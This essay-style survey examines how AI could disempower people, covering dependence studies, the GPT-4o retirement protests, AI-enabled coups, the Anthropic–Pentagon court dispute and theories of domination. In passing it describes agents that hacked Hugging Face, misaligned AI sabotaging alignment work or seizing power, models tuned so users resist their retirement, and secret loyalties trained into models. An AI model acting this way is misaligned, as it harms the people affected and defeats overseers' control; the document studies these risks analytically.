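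An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each conversation after a simpler model had screened out the irrelevant ones. The researchers also looked for circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely, such as emotional attachment. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe cases:

| What the model looked for | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
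| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| User in a vulnerable state | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance on the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Signs of actual distortion were also rare. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret something later may never return to tell the chatbot.

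In this study, "disempowerment" means something milder than losing the ability to shape one's life and society. One bad conversation could disempower someone who recovers the next day. Most of the findings are therefore evidence of influence, but the cases of severe reliance are evidence of dependence, since the researchers reserved that rating for people who seemed unable to function without the AI. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, and some kept coming back after saying they meant to manage alone. The study does not show that any institution lost control.

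The study also cannot show whether people become more dependent over time, as lock-in requires, because it examined single conversations and did not follow individuals. The data come from one company's product, and two of the four researchers work there. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels.

A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate may help explain why deference persists. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when they appeared to have acted against their values, but stayed above it when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know the belief was false and so had no reason to blame its source.

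Companies use ratings like these in training, so they could make assistants more disempowering without meaning to. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like and helps to train assistants. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers that the model scored highest did not substantially raise the share of disempowering ones, but did not lower it either. According to Anthropic, users gave up their judgment voluntarily and Claude went along with it, without pushing them in any direction.

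### Attachment to a model

GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed it for most users. Many people who liked the model protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back as an option. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag during nine days of that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% said the user relied on it for work; some did both. One user had treated the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss "a huge blow". Many others objected mainly to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people often exaggerate for an audience, so we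 cannot infer from these percentages how common attachment is among ChatGPT's users.

Wu collected 61,846 posts in several languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and found similar reasons. People wrote about a relationship formed through long use and doubted that the new models were an adequate replacement. This sample is larger and covers both removals, but it has the same bias, because people who did not miss GPT-4o had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to classify the posts.

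When users are attached to a model, withdrawing it can harm the company as well as upset them. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which examines reactions in Japan, argues that companies may keep older models running to avoid a backlash, even when those models have known safety problems. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A model could therefore stay in use without wanting to, because the training that made it pleasant to talk to also led users to defend it.

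However, the protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement by only about six months. By the end, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could be several hundred thousand people, and the share would surely have been higher if GPT-4o had remained the default. A few days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to recreate it for themselves.

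The episode shows that a model can strongly influence people and that some of them come to depend on it. It is poor evidence of a loss of control, at least by OpenAI, which removed the model twice. Users had much less control, but that was because OpenAI, not GPT-4o, made the decision. A harder test of control would be a model that half of all users loved and that its developer had found to be unsafe.

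### Why electricity does not dominate anyone

An obvious objection to the dependence view is that people have long relied on technology. Hardly anyone in a rich country would accept the hardship of giving up electricity. A society that gave up writing would lose its laws and most of its science. By the test in the hospital example, giving up either one stopped being worthwhile long ago, yet it would be silly to say that electricity dominates us.

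People may also worry too much about lost skills. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon whom Tanner quotes, feared that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. *Who's in Charge?* makes a similar point about sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. It holds that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need that skill to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on that judgment.

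The objection refutes the view that dependence is itself a loss of control. It also helps to show when dependence becomes one, which is when people can neither leave a system nor change what it does. A household cannot give up electricity, but it decides how to use it and may be able to change supplier. Voters can also elect a government that will regulate prices or build different power stations. In Hirschman's terms, people have lost exit but kept voice. Writing is similar, since readers can compare texts and write replies.

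Dependence on AI does not have to cross that line. Someone who uses it to translate letters depends on it much as they would on a dictionary. The invented city crossed the line by depending on its forecasting system, not by depending on electricity itself.

### When people need the system to decide whether to leave

AI also differs from electricity in that it can take over the judgment people need to decide whether to keep it. Engineers can work out the cause of a power cut themselves. To decide whether to keep its scheduling system, the hospital group has to estimate how much harm the system does and what it would cost to replace, but after a few years only that system, or another like it, may be able to produce those estimates.

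Suppose the system estimates the harm at 60 when the true figure is 100. It isn't trying to protect itself, but its records leave out patients who gave up waiting and went elsewhere. The group compares 60 with the cost of leaving, which is about 53 in year 2 and 61 in year 3, so leaving seems worthwhile only through year 2. An unintentional error has shortened the time for a sound decision from six years to two. An experienced scheduler might have noticed the missing patients, but the schedulers have retired.

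AI could also change what people want. Mitelut and colleagues argue that most work on alignment treats people's intentions as fixed, even though an AI system that makes recommendations helps to form them. In their simulations, AI could drastically change people's goals and values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. If this happened to the hospital's managers, they might stop seeing long waits for complicated patients as harmful, and would then see no reason to stop using the AI system.

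The simulated people were far simpler than real ones, who can learn from colleagues, patients and newspapers that they are wrong. Mitelut and colleagues also make the stronger claim that systems trained to satisfy people will tend to reduce human control, because that eventually becomes the simplest way to do well in training. This prediction would need evidence from real systems. They propose making the preservation of human control a separate objective, but they think AI systems must increasingly do the evaluating, which would leave people relying on AI to judge whether they rely on it too much.

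Another difference is that one AI model can do many tasks. When calculators replaced mental arithmetic, people could still ask an accountant whether the results looked sensible. The hospital group might ask consultants to review its scheduling system, but the consultants may use the same model, and so may the regulator who reads their report. All of them could then miss the same patients. They could avoid this by using models that make different mistakes, or by checking some records by hand.

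The group could protect itself fairly cheaply by employing a few people to telephone a sample of patients every year, including those who had left the waiting list, and estimate the harm without using the system. In most years they would probably find nothing wrong, which would make their jobs easy to cut.

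## The view that the intent comes from people

People who hold this view worry that AI could help concentrate power in the hands of a few people. They do not need to settle whether AI systems have motives, because people already have them. An AI system that always obeyed its users could make this worse, depending on who they were. The sceptic's argument does not address this danger, because its premises are about the motives of machines.

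Some people who hold this view also think that fear of AI takeover distracts the public from the danger posed by the people who control AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that the real danger is the concentration of computing and economic power in a handful of companies. Its case rests partly on the claims that AI systems had shown no sign of improving themselves and that people controlled every stage of their development. Those claims have become harder to defend, since AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. But the worry about companies never depended on AI being weak and, if anything, is stronger when AI is more capable, because more capable systems give more power to whoever controls them.

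### How AI could replace the people who might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Rulers and would-be rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI could do the work of such a unit, and of the officials and technicians behind it, plotters would need to persuade far fewer people.

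Kulveit and colleagues worry that competition could gradually remove this check without anyone planning it. Davidson and colleagues consider what happens if someone deliberately uses the opportunity. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. An insider at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade. The people best placed to do these things are heads of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officers.

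A plot that needs fewer people is more likely to stay secret. Suppose a plot fails if any participant exposes it, and each participant independently has a 1% chance of doing so. A plot that needs 500 people has a 0.7% chance of staying secret, while one that needs 20 has an 82% chance. Real participants don't act independently, because fear can keep them all quiet and one person's refusal can encourage others to refuse.

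AI systems are even less independent. If 480 copies of one model replaced 480 people, they would probably all obey an order or all refuse it, depending on how people had trained the model. But a model that reliably refused to help with a coup might be a better safeguard than the people it replaced. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to build AI systems that follow the law and refuse such orders, and to have outsiders check models for secret loyalties.

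The plotters would also have to trust the AI. In a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that such a coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters could not easily use other people to control the systems. A person's attempt to seize power could therefore give a power-seeking AI system an opportunity that it would otherwise have to create.

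Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the case for the danger rests on the argument that AI could replace the people a plot needs. This is convincing for work done on computers, such as surveillance, hacking and running a ministry. It is less convincing for holding a capital city, which would still take soldiers until robots can do their job. But a plot might need far fewer soldiers well before then, and it becomes easier to organise with each person it can do without.

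### A plan from a person and capability from a machine

A paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a catastrophe could happen even if the machine has no agency. It starts from Carlsmith's analysis, in which a dangerous AI system combines advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of what it could gain by having power over people. The paper argues that the machine needs only the capability, because a person can supply the planning and the understanding.

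The paper adapts a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In the new version, the system is extremely good at its task but cannot plan strategically and does not understand its situation. A person who wants power writes the plan and makes the judgment calls, such as when the system should act and when it should hide. That person also keeps others from detecting the system and puts more copies to work. The paper's real-world example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. The worm had no agency, and the attack took years of human planning.

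One could object that the person and the system together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so there is an agent after all. The forum paper answers that it still matters where the agency is, for three reasons:

- **Prevention.** Laws, access controls and police work can stop a person from misusing AI, but stopping a machine from developing dangerous goals is a technical problem.
- **Detection.** A person who directs AI systems has to communicate with them and move resources around, which leaves traces that a machine's internal reasoning may not.
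- **Scale.** One person can direct only so many systems, whereas systems that plan for themselves have no such limit.

The objection is right that the person and the machine together are an agent, and the reply is mostly compatible with this. But the reply shows that someone who examined only the machine would miss the danger. The last of the three differences reduces the danger somewhat, because a single person's attention limits how much they can do.

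The forum paper predicts that this danger will arrive first, because AI could become very capable well before it could plan. That looks less likely now that AI agents carry out long projects from a short instruction. A would-be ruler in 2026 could delegate much of the planning to the system, which would leave fewer traces of the ruler's involvement and free up time to direct more systems. The goal would still come from the person, so the danger remains, but it is harder to detect and limit than the paper suggests.

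The paper also argues that such a takeover would be catastrophic even if the person behind it survived and kept control, because nearly everyone else would have permanently lost the ability to govern themselves. This is a good argument if the loss is permanent, but human rulers die and their allies fall out. The paper does not explain how the ruler's power would survive either event.

### Davidson's dilemma

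Defenders of the structural view have to explain why power would end up with nobody rather than with a few people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson argues that every convincing version of gradual disempowerment has one of two features. Either the AI systems are misaligned, so they fail to represent the interests of the people they work for, or a small group of people ends up with the power that everyone else has lost. He therefore thinks gradual disempowerment is a useful way to study misaligned AI and power concentration, but doubts that it is an important risk of its own.

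Suppose that every AI system serves its owner's interests and tells its owner the truth, and that AI does all the work, so human wages disappear. The income then goes to the people who own companies, land and computers. Their AI systems can invest for them as well as any other AI could, so they would not need to let AI own the wealth in order to compete. If AI systems did earn wages, the supply of new copies would push those wages down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over. Some people would still control this world, though it would be very unequal because most people own little.

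Davidson applies similar reasoning to culture and the state. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still choose what to pay for. Only dozens of people lead the most powerful countries and AI companies. If they were about to lose power through competition, truthful AI advisers would warn them, and they could agree to stop. Because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each would have a reason to keep the agreement. He guesses that scenarios in which all people lose power, even though developers have solved technical alignment, are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He offers no calculation, so the estimate is best read as an indication of how much he doubts these scenarios.

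Davidson also tries to make the strongest case he can for the opposing view. Suppose customers prefer AI that flatters them and excuses what they do. Companies could build truthful AI, but they stop selling it because it makes them look bad, and they come to believe that their products are already truthful. Meanwhile, more people adopt the view that AI deserves to inherit the world, partly because it justifies how they already live. No adviser warns the leaders, because the leaders use the same flattering AI as everyone else. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts it because AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check it, and employees would want truthful AI for their own use.

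The weakest part of the dilemma is the word "misaligned". Another *Gradual Disempowerment* author replied under Davidson's post that misalignment is an extremely weak condition to rely on, because current systems already meet it. If the word applies to every AI system that serves its owner imperfectly, the misalignment half of the dilemma covers most realistic futures, including many in which no AI system seeks power, which are the futures the structural view is about.

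Davidson accepts that AI could be somewhat misaligned without seeking power, and that this would be a distinct and interesting threat, but he doubts that the misalignment would last. People could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and if those systems were good enough to help, each improvement would make the next one easier. If the systems didn't help, either they would be sabotaging the work, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI, or people would probably notice the lack of progress. This argument is reasonable as long as people can tell good alignment research from research that only looks good. If they can't, mildly misaligned systems could stay in use for years.

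### Institutions whose heads do not control them

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need not fit either half of the dilemma. He calls an AI system "aligned" if it does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He thinks the important question is whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, officials would end up approving decisions they no longer really made. If it served one person, such as the president, a republic would turn into a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both citizens and the state itself would fight this.

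Kulveit assumes that AI systems inside institutions will serve those institutions. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent.

Davidson asked in return what would make a government's AI loyal to the state rather than to the people who run it. Why wouldn't those people foresee the problem and adjust the AI? And if the AI did serve the state, why wouldn't it pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its citizens? These are good questions because someone has to decide what the AI is for. Shariff (2026) similarly argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that AI agents shift leverage within a company to whoever controls their objectives and permissions.

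One possible answer is that the law might not let them. Suppose a country forbids ministers to change the instructions of the AI that selects taxpayers for audit, because a minister could otherwise use it against political opponents. This rule is a sensible protection against the abuses that worry Davidson and colleagues, but it also stops a minister from correcting the AI if it treats honest taxpayers unfairly. Letting one person change such systems may concentrate power in that person, but if nobody can change them, the result is the institution Kulveit describes.

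The country could avoid both by letting parliament change the instructions by ordinary majority vote. Kulveit would then have to explain why parliament would fail to act. Perhaps its members would not understand the system well enough to know what to change, or would rely on the same system for advice. The same could happen to a president, so Davidson's confidence in truthful advisers is an important assumption.

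The other author answered instead that leaders could have the power to adjust the AI and choose not to. A leader might agree to let an AI system take over after a hundred years in exchange for being rich and powerful until then. Leaders who refused such bargains could fall behind those who accepted them. They could all agree to stop, but they would first have to agree on how to share the benefits, and no division is obviously correct.

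This seems to be the strongest reply to Davidson because it requires only that leaders care more about their own lifetimes than about what comes later, which is a modest assumption. It does not require misaligned AI or badly informed leaders. But the same leaders would hold power for a century first, so the reply describes a period of power concentration that ends with everyone losing control. Preventing the concentration might also prevent that loss of control.

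### What this leaves of the structural view

Davidson's argument weakens the claim that competition between AI-run firms and states would leave no person in control. But he accepts that owners and officials could end up with nearly all the power by letting markets and politics take their course, without a coup or even a plan. The structural view may therefore be right about how most people would lose their influence, even if it is wrong that everyone would.

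A citizen who has no wage and whose government can ignore her might not care much whether a ruling group or a market is responsible. The difference matters more to anyone looking for a remedy. Unlike a market, a ruling group can change its mind, and other people can try to bargain with it, take it to court or remove it. But it can also see reformers coming and act to stop them, which a market cannot do.

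The causal reading of the sceptic's argument holds up well in this scenario, because the ruling group would be an agent that defends the arrangement. But the argument offers little reassurance here, since that agent is human. If most of humanity permanently lost its say in how it is governed, that would be a catastrophe by Bales and colleagues' definition.

### The Pentagon and Claude

In 2026, a dispute over who may set limits on an AI system went to US courts. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pentagon head Pete Hegseth demanded in February that the company accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. In March, Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within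 180 days.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision on 25 September by two votes to one. The case depended on a 2018 law that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. As Bot Mutiny reports, the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

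The D.C. Circuit's reasoning comes close to treating the ability to retrain a model as a threat in itself. Every AI developer has that ability, so if it were enough, any company that replaced Anthropic would be a risk too. But the court also pointed to evidence that Anthropic would use its control. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the dispute was a misunderstanding. It also said that it had no remote "kill switch". The court replied that the company shapes every new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones.

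The reasoning resembles that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires both a dangerous capability and a propensity to use it. The majority found both in the company, and traced Claude's refusals to the people who had trained it. During the hearing in May, however, Judge Gregory Katsas came closer to locating the problem in the machine. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said that even setting the kill switch aside, a concern would remain because "The model is unpredictable". Other companies' models would be unpredictable too.

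Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the law to subversive and deceptive acts, whereas Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for using dictionary definitions of key terms when Congress's record describes the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology industry association that joined a brief supporting Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

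A federal judge in California had reached a very different result on 27 August, when she reviewed a separate designation under another law. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. She concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Gellis and Masnick report in *supply chain risk* that she also found a due process violation and issued a permanent injunction.

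The two rulings conflict less about capacity than they seem to, because the California case involved a narrower definition of risk, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute the California judge's conclusions under that definition. They disagree more directly about the government's motive. The appeals court held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what it had said in public. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

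Both sides could say they were resisting a concentration of power. Claude's restrictions made it a little like an official who can refuse an order, the check that Davidson and colleagues fear losing. That check weakens if the government can exclude any supplier whose model refuses. A model that accepted all lawful uses could still refuse to help with a coup, which is illegal, but the people giving the orders might also be the ones telling it what the law allows. Yet nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that could decide which operations an army may carry out would itself hold a great deal of power. Congress could reduce both problems by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so that neither the company nor the Pentagon set them alone.

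## Must domination have a dominator?

The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's control over Claude as a risk even though it had no reason to doubt the company's intentions. Many political philosophers similarly assess domination by what powerful people could do to others, whatever they intend. This approach is a problem for the conceptual reading of the sceptic's first premise, which holds that domination by definition requires an agent with a motivation of its own. The best-known theory of domination requires an agent but no motive to dominate, and some rival theories require no dominating agent.

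### Power that its holder never uses

The best-known theory of domination is neo-republicanism, which takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome. The Romans called a slave's master a *dominus*. A slave with a kind or lazy master might go for years without interference, but could still do only what the master allowed. Neo-republicans such as Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett conclude that people can be unfree even when everyone leaves them alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), they also hold that powerful people cannot reduce domination by restraining themselves, and that only an outside check can reduce it.

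According to Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, an agent dominates someone in a choice if it can interfere with that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose an employer could fire staff for speaking out about the government, but lets them say what they like at election time. The employer still dominates them, because they speak freely only with its permission. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as choices about where to live or whom to associate with.

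Under this definition, an agent can dominate without wanting to. The employer may care only about selling shoes. But the agent must know it has the power, because Pettit reasons that someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere isn't really able to interfere. The people under that power need not know about it.

Pettit counts any system as an agent if it reliably achieves a goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representation of its surroundings. He applies this to groups of people, such as a team of lifeguards, but a chess program seems to qualify too. Lovett also requires the ability to act intentionally on beliefs and desires, and it is harder to say whether AI systems have that ability. Neither philosopher requires that the agent want power. A sceptic who uses either philosopher's definition can therefore say that domination needs an agent, but not that the agent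 must have a drive to dominate.

Requiring awareness probably excludes more AI systems than the definition of an agent does. The forecaster in the invented city has no representation of the residents or of the fact that its output could leave them without light. Claude Mythos 5 comes closer to meeting the requirement, because it could recognise when asked that an attack would harm real people. Two systems could therefore have the same influence over people's lives while only one of them could count as dominating them.

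### The mugger in the park

In *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), Dorothea Gädeke builds on neo-republicanism but argues that whether one person dominates another depends on the norms and practices of their society. Gädeke imagines a mugger who points a gun at someone in a park. If the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger seems to dominate everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. Pettit can narrow this to the people the mugger is aware of, but that still includes people he has no interest in robbing. If the mugger dominates only the person at gunpoint, domination means the same as interference, and a kind slave owner who doesn't interfere with his slaves would not dominate them.

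Gädeke solves this by asking what makes the power last. Suppose society tolerates the mugging of women but punishes the mugging of men. The mugger then dominates the women he has noticed, because he can rely on getting away with mugging them, but he does not dominate the men. If society punished both, he would be a danger to everyone but would dominate nobody. Pettit disagrees and still thinks a mugger can dominate a victim by exploiting a chance opportunity.

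On Gädeke's account, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did harm without dominating anyone. Like a mugger in a well-policed park, they exploited an opening that people could close. An AI system whose assessments courts, employers and insurers all accepted as final would come much closer to dominating people, even if it never broke a rule.

Gädeke calls the mugger's power over the women interpersonal domination, and argues that they suffer another kind even when he is not there. A woman in this society might work at a helpdesk for women, live in a women's community and have no man in her life with power over her. Gädeke reports that, in Pettit's view, she is only at risk of domination. Gädeke thinks she already suffers systemic domination, because she lives under norms that lower her standing and that she has no part in shaping.

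Systemic domination has no particular dominator, but Gädeke insists that it is "not agent-less", because countless people sustain its norms by acting on them. She sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien powerful enough to rule without such support, because she understands domination as a social practice between humans. Her theory therefore fits AI that people have built into their institutions better than it fits a superintelligence that has escaped them.

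### Domination by laws and markets

Rafeeq Hasan, in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021), holds that institutions themselves dominate. In his view, slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. Part of the case for this is that masters owe their power to institutions. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* similarly calls the slave owner's arbitrary power a function of a legal system. Without that system, the owner would be one person trying to control another by force.

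In Truthout's *Dismantling Domination*, the political theorist William Clare Roberts reads Karl Marx as saying that the market dominates capitalists as well as workers, since capitalists "must act as they do or be replaced" by more effective ones. Each person's livelihood depends on decisions by many others that nobody can predict or control. On this reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a market is like a tyrant because it can't be challenged. A firm can compete by selling something better or cheaper, but this keeps the market going instead of challenging it.

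This is close to Critch's stories about companies that automate because their rivals do. A manager who would rather keep human staff is in the same position as Marx's capitalist. Critch declined to call the process an agent, and Roberts's reading of Marx shows that we can call it domination without calling it an agent.

### Whether structures only make domination possible

Neo-republicans reply that laws and markets help people dominate one another but do not dominate anyone themselves. *Up Close and Personal*, a paper on domination at work, defends this reply by arguing that a dominator must have a real choice about whether to interfere. Someone forced at gunpoint to guard a prisoner doesn't dominate the prisoner, because both are subject to the will of whoever holds the gun.

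The paper accepts that the concentrated ownership of factories and offices compels most people to work for some employer. It calls this ownership a cause of domination because workers end up facing a boss whose power they can't control. The paper argues that there is no need to count the property system as another dominator, since anyone who objects to the boss's power already has a reason to object to whatever produces it.

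This is convincing as long as somebody at the end of the chain has a choice, but less so if competition leaves nobody with one. Suppose every firm has to use AI to set its prices and wages, and any firm that overrules the AI goes bankrupt. The firm's managers would then be like the guard at gunpoint, except that nobody would be holding the gun. A neo-republican would have to say that the firm's workers are not dominated, however little control they have over their lives. As the paper notes, real managers usually have some discretion over things like how fast people must work and how they dress. AI could take over those decisions too, but someone would probably still be able to change its instructions.

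### How a loose definition makes domination trivial

It would make little sense to call domination an injustice if it were unavoidable, and neo-republicans face a version of this problem. For almost anything a person does, some group of other people could prevent it if they all joined forces. A class of students could drive its professor from the room, for example, though few professors need to fear this. If the mere possibility of such a group were enough for domination, everyone would always be dominated.

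Pettit answers that a group that could form and dominate someone is different from a group that already has the power to do so. Hostile, racist customers in a café dominate a visitor if each knows that the others would support an attempt to throw the visitor out. If none of them knows this, the visitor is at risk, but the group does not yet have that power. Lovett calls people who are ready to act together in this way a latent team.

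Many copies of one AI model run at the same time, and each may behave much as the others do. Under this answer, the copies might count as a latent team without ever having communicated, if they could predict one another well enough to rely on each other's support. Otherwise, they would pose only the risk that a team might form. Pettit does not discuss this case. A developer could test whether copies of a model predict that other copies will cooperate.

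Structural theories also need to limit what counts as domination, because every society has rules that nobody chose. Bad weather can restrict people severely, but it cannot dominate them because it isn't a social arrangement. Language is a social arrangement that constrains its speakers, but Gädeke doesn't count it as domination because all of them can usually interpret and change its rules. In *On power and responsibility* (2006), the political scientist Clarissa Hayward proposes a similar test, holding that power relations are more legitimate the more they enable the people they affect to help reshape them.

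By this test, a hospital's AI scheduling system would be objectionable if neither patients nor doctors could influence its timetable. The test keeps the concept of structural domination from applying to everything, though it will often be hard to say how much influence over a rule is enough.

### Hayward and Lukes on power without a culprit

In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to flatten his house. The driver says that he would lose his job if he refused, and that someone else would soon take his place. The order came from the bank, which takes orders from the East. When the farmer asks whom he can shoot, the driver answers, "Maybe there's nobody to shoot."

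In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) debate whether "power" is the right word for such cases. Lukes, a sociologist, thinks power belongs to agents who could have acted otherwise and whom others can hold responsible, even if they didn't intend the result or do anything. Officials who could have made housing available to poor people but failed to notice the problem had power over those people. But if the housing shortage resulted only from many families and firms separately pursuing their own interests, Lukes would attribute it to structure, not power.

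He worries that talk of structures gives powerful people an excuse. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that under the Constitution, state and local officials were the first responders. A Michigan sheriff, Warren Evans, sent food, water and a rescue team without a formal request, although his governor had asked him to wait. The comparison suggests that some officials had more freedom to act than they claimed.

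Hayward replies that a constraint can outlast the people who created it. From the 1930s to the early 1960s, a US housing agency insured the mortgages on nearly a third of the country's new homes. Less than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans, and the agency encouraged white buyers to settle in segregated areas. By the time it stopped discriminating, many white families had a financial interest in keeping their neighbourhoods as they were. They could exclude poorer people by protecting property values and voting on local land use. Hayward thinks students of power should criticise this arrangement because people made it and could change it, even if no one alive is to blame.

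Her example also bears on the causal reading of the sceptic's premise. Agents created the arrangement, but it could continue without them afterwards. A sceptic could fairly answer that the homeowners, who defended the arrangement, were agents too.

Hayward and Lukes both distinguish moral responsibility, which concerns blame, from political responsibility, which can fall on people who did not cause a problem but can help solve it. They disagree mainly about whether to speak of power when nobody is to blame, and each is right about a likely mistake. A company that blames "the algorithm" for a decision it could have changed is making the kind of excuse Lukes warns about, while Hayward's worry applies to an inspector who finds no wrongdoer in an automated benefits office and concludes that nothing is wrong.

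### Whether a friendly superintelligence would be a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to AI. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that if computers ever took control, people would be lucky to be kept as pets. Many researchers have since asked how to make a superintelligent system friendly. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people under a friendly system would still be like pets with a kind owner.

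Sparrow considers several ways a friendly system might leave people free. It could interfere only when this served their interests, but a benevolent dictator could do the same and his subjects would still not be free. It could ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow argues that a government that listens to its citizens leaves them free only if they can also overthrow it, and he thinks a superintelligence could defeat any such attempt. Even a guarantee that the system would never want to harm people would not be enough, because it could still harm them if it did want to. People would be free only if the system were unable to act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

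Sparrow regards the AI system itself as the dominator. He thinks it would dominate people even if it had only good motives, so he rejects the sceptic's argument that a system with harmless motives is safe. But his argument assumes that the system is an agent and that nobody can check its power. He takes the second assumption from writers on superintelligence, and says it is "an article of faith" for them. LeCun, who expects people to remain in charge, could accept everything Sparrow says about freedom and still deny that AI will have such unchecked power.

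Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, agrees that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and reduce our freedom, but disputes that this would necessarily be bad. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning would also give us reason to hope that God does not exist, because a perfectly good God could interfere in our lives and we could not remove God from power. Anyone who would like God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.

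Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by technology, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might rival it. In one version, a superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In another, it can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, although people in it are less free. He also compares the superintelligence to parents. Children can't control the power their parents have over them, but that power may be worth having for the sake of good care. He thinks we should want to be "optimally free", with as much freedom as possible while leaving room for someone to interfere when that is right.

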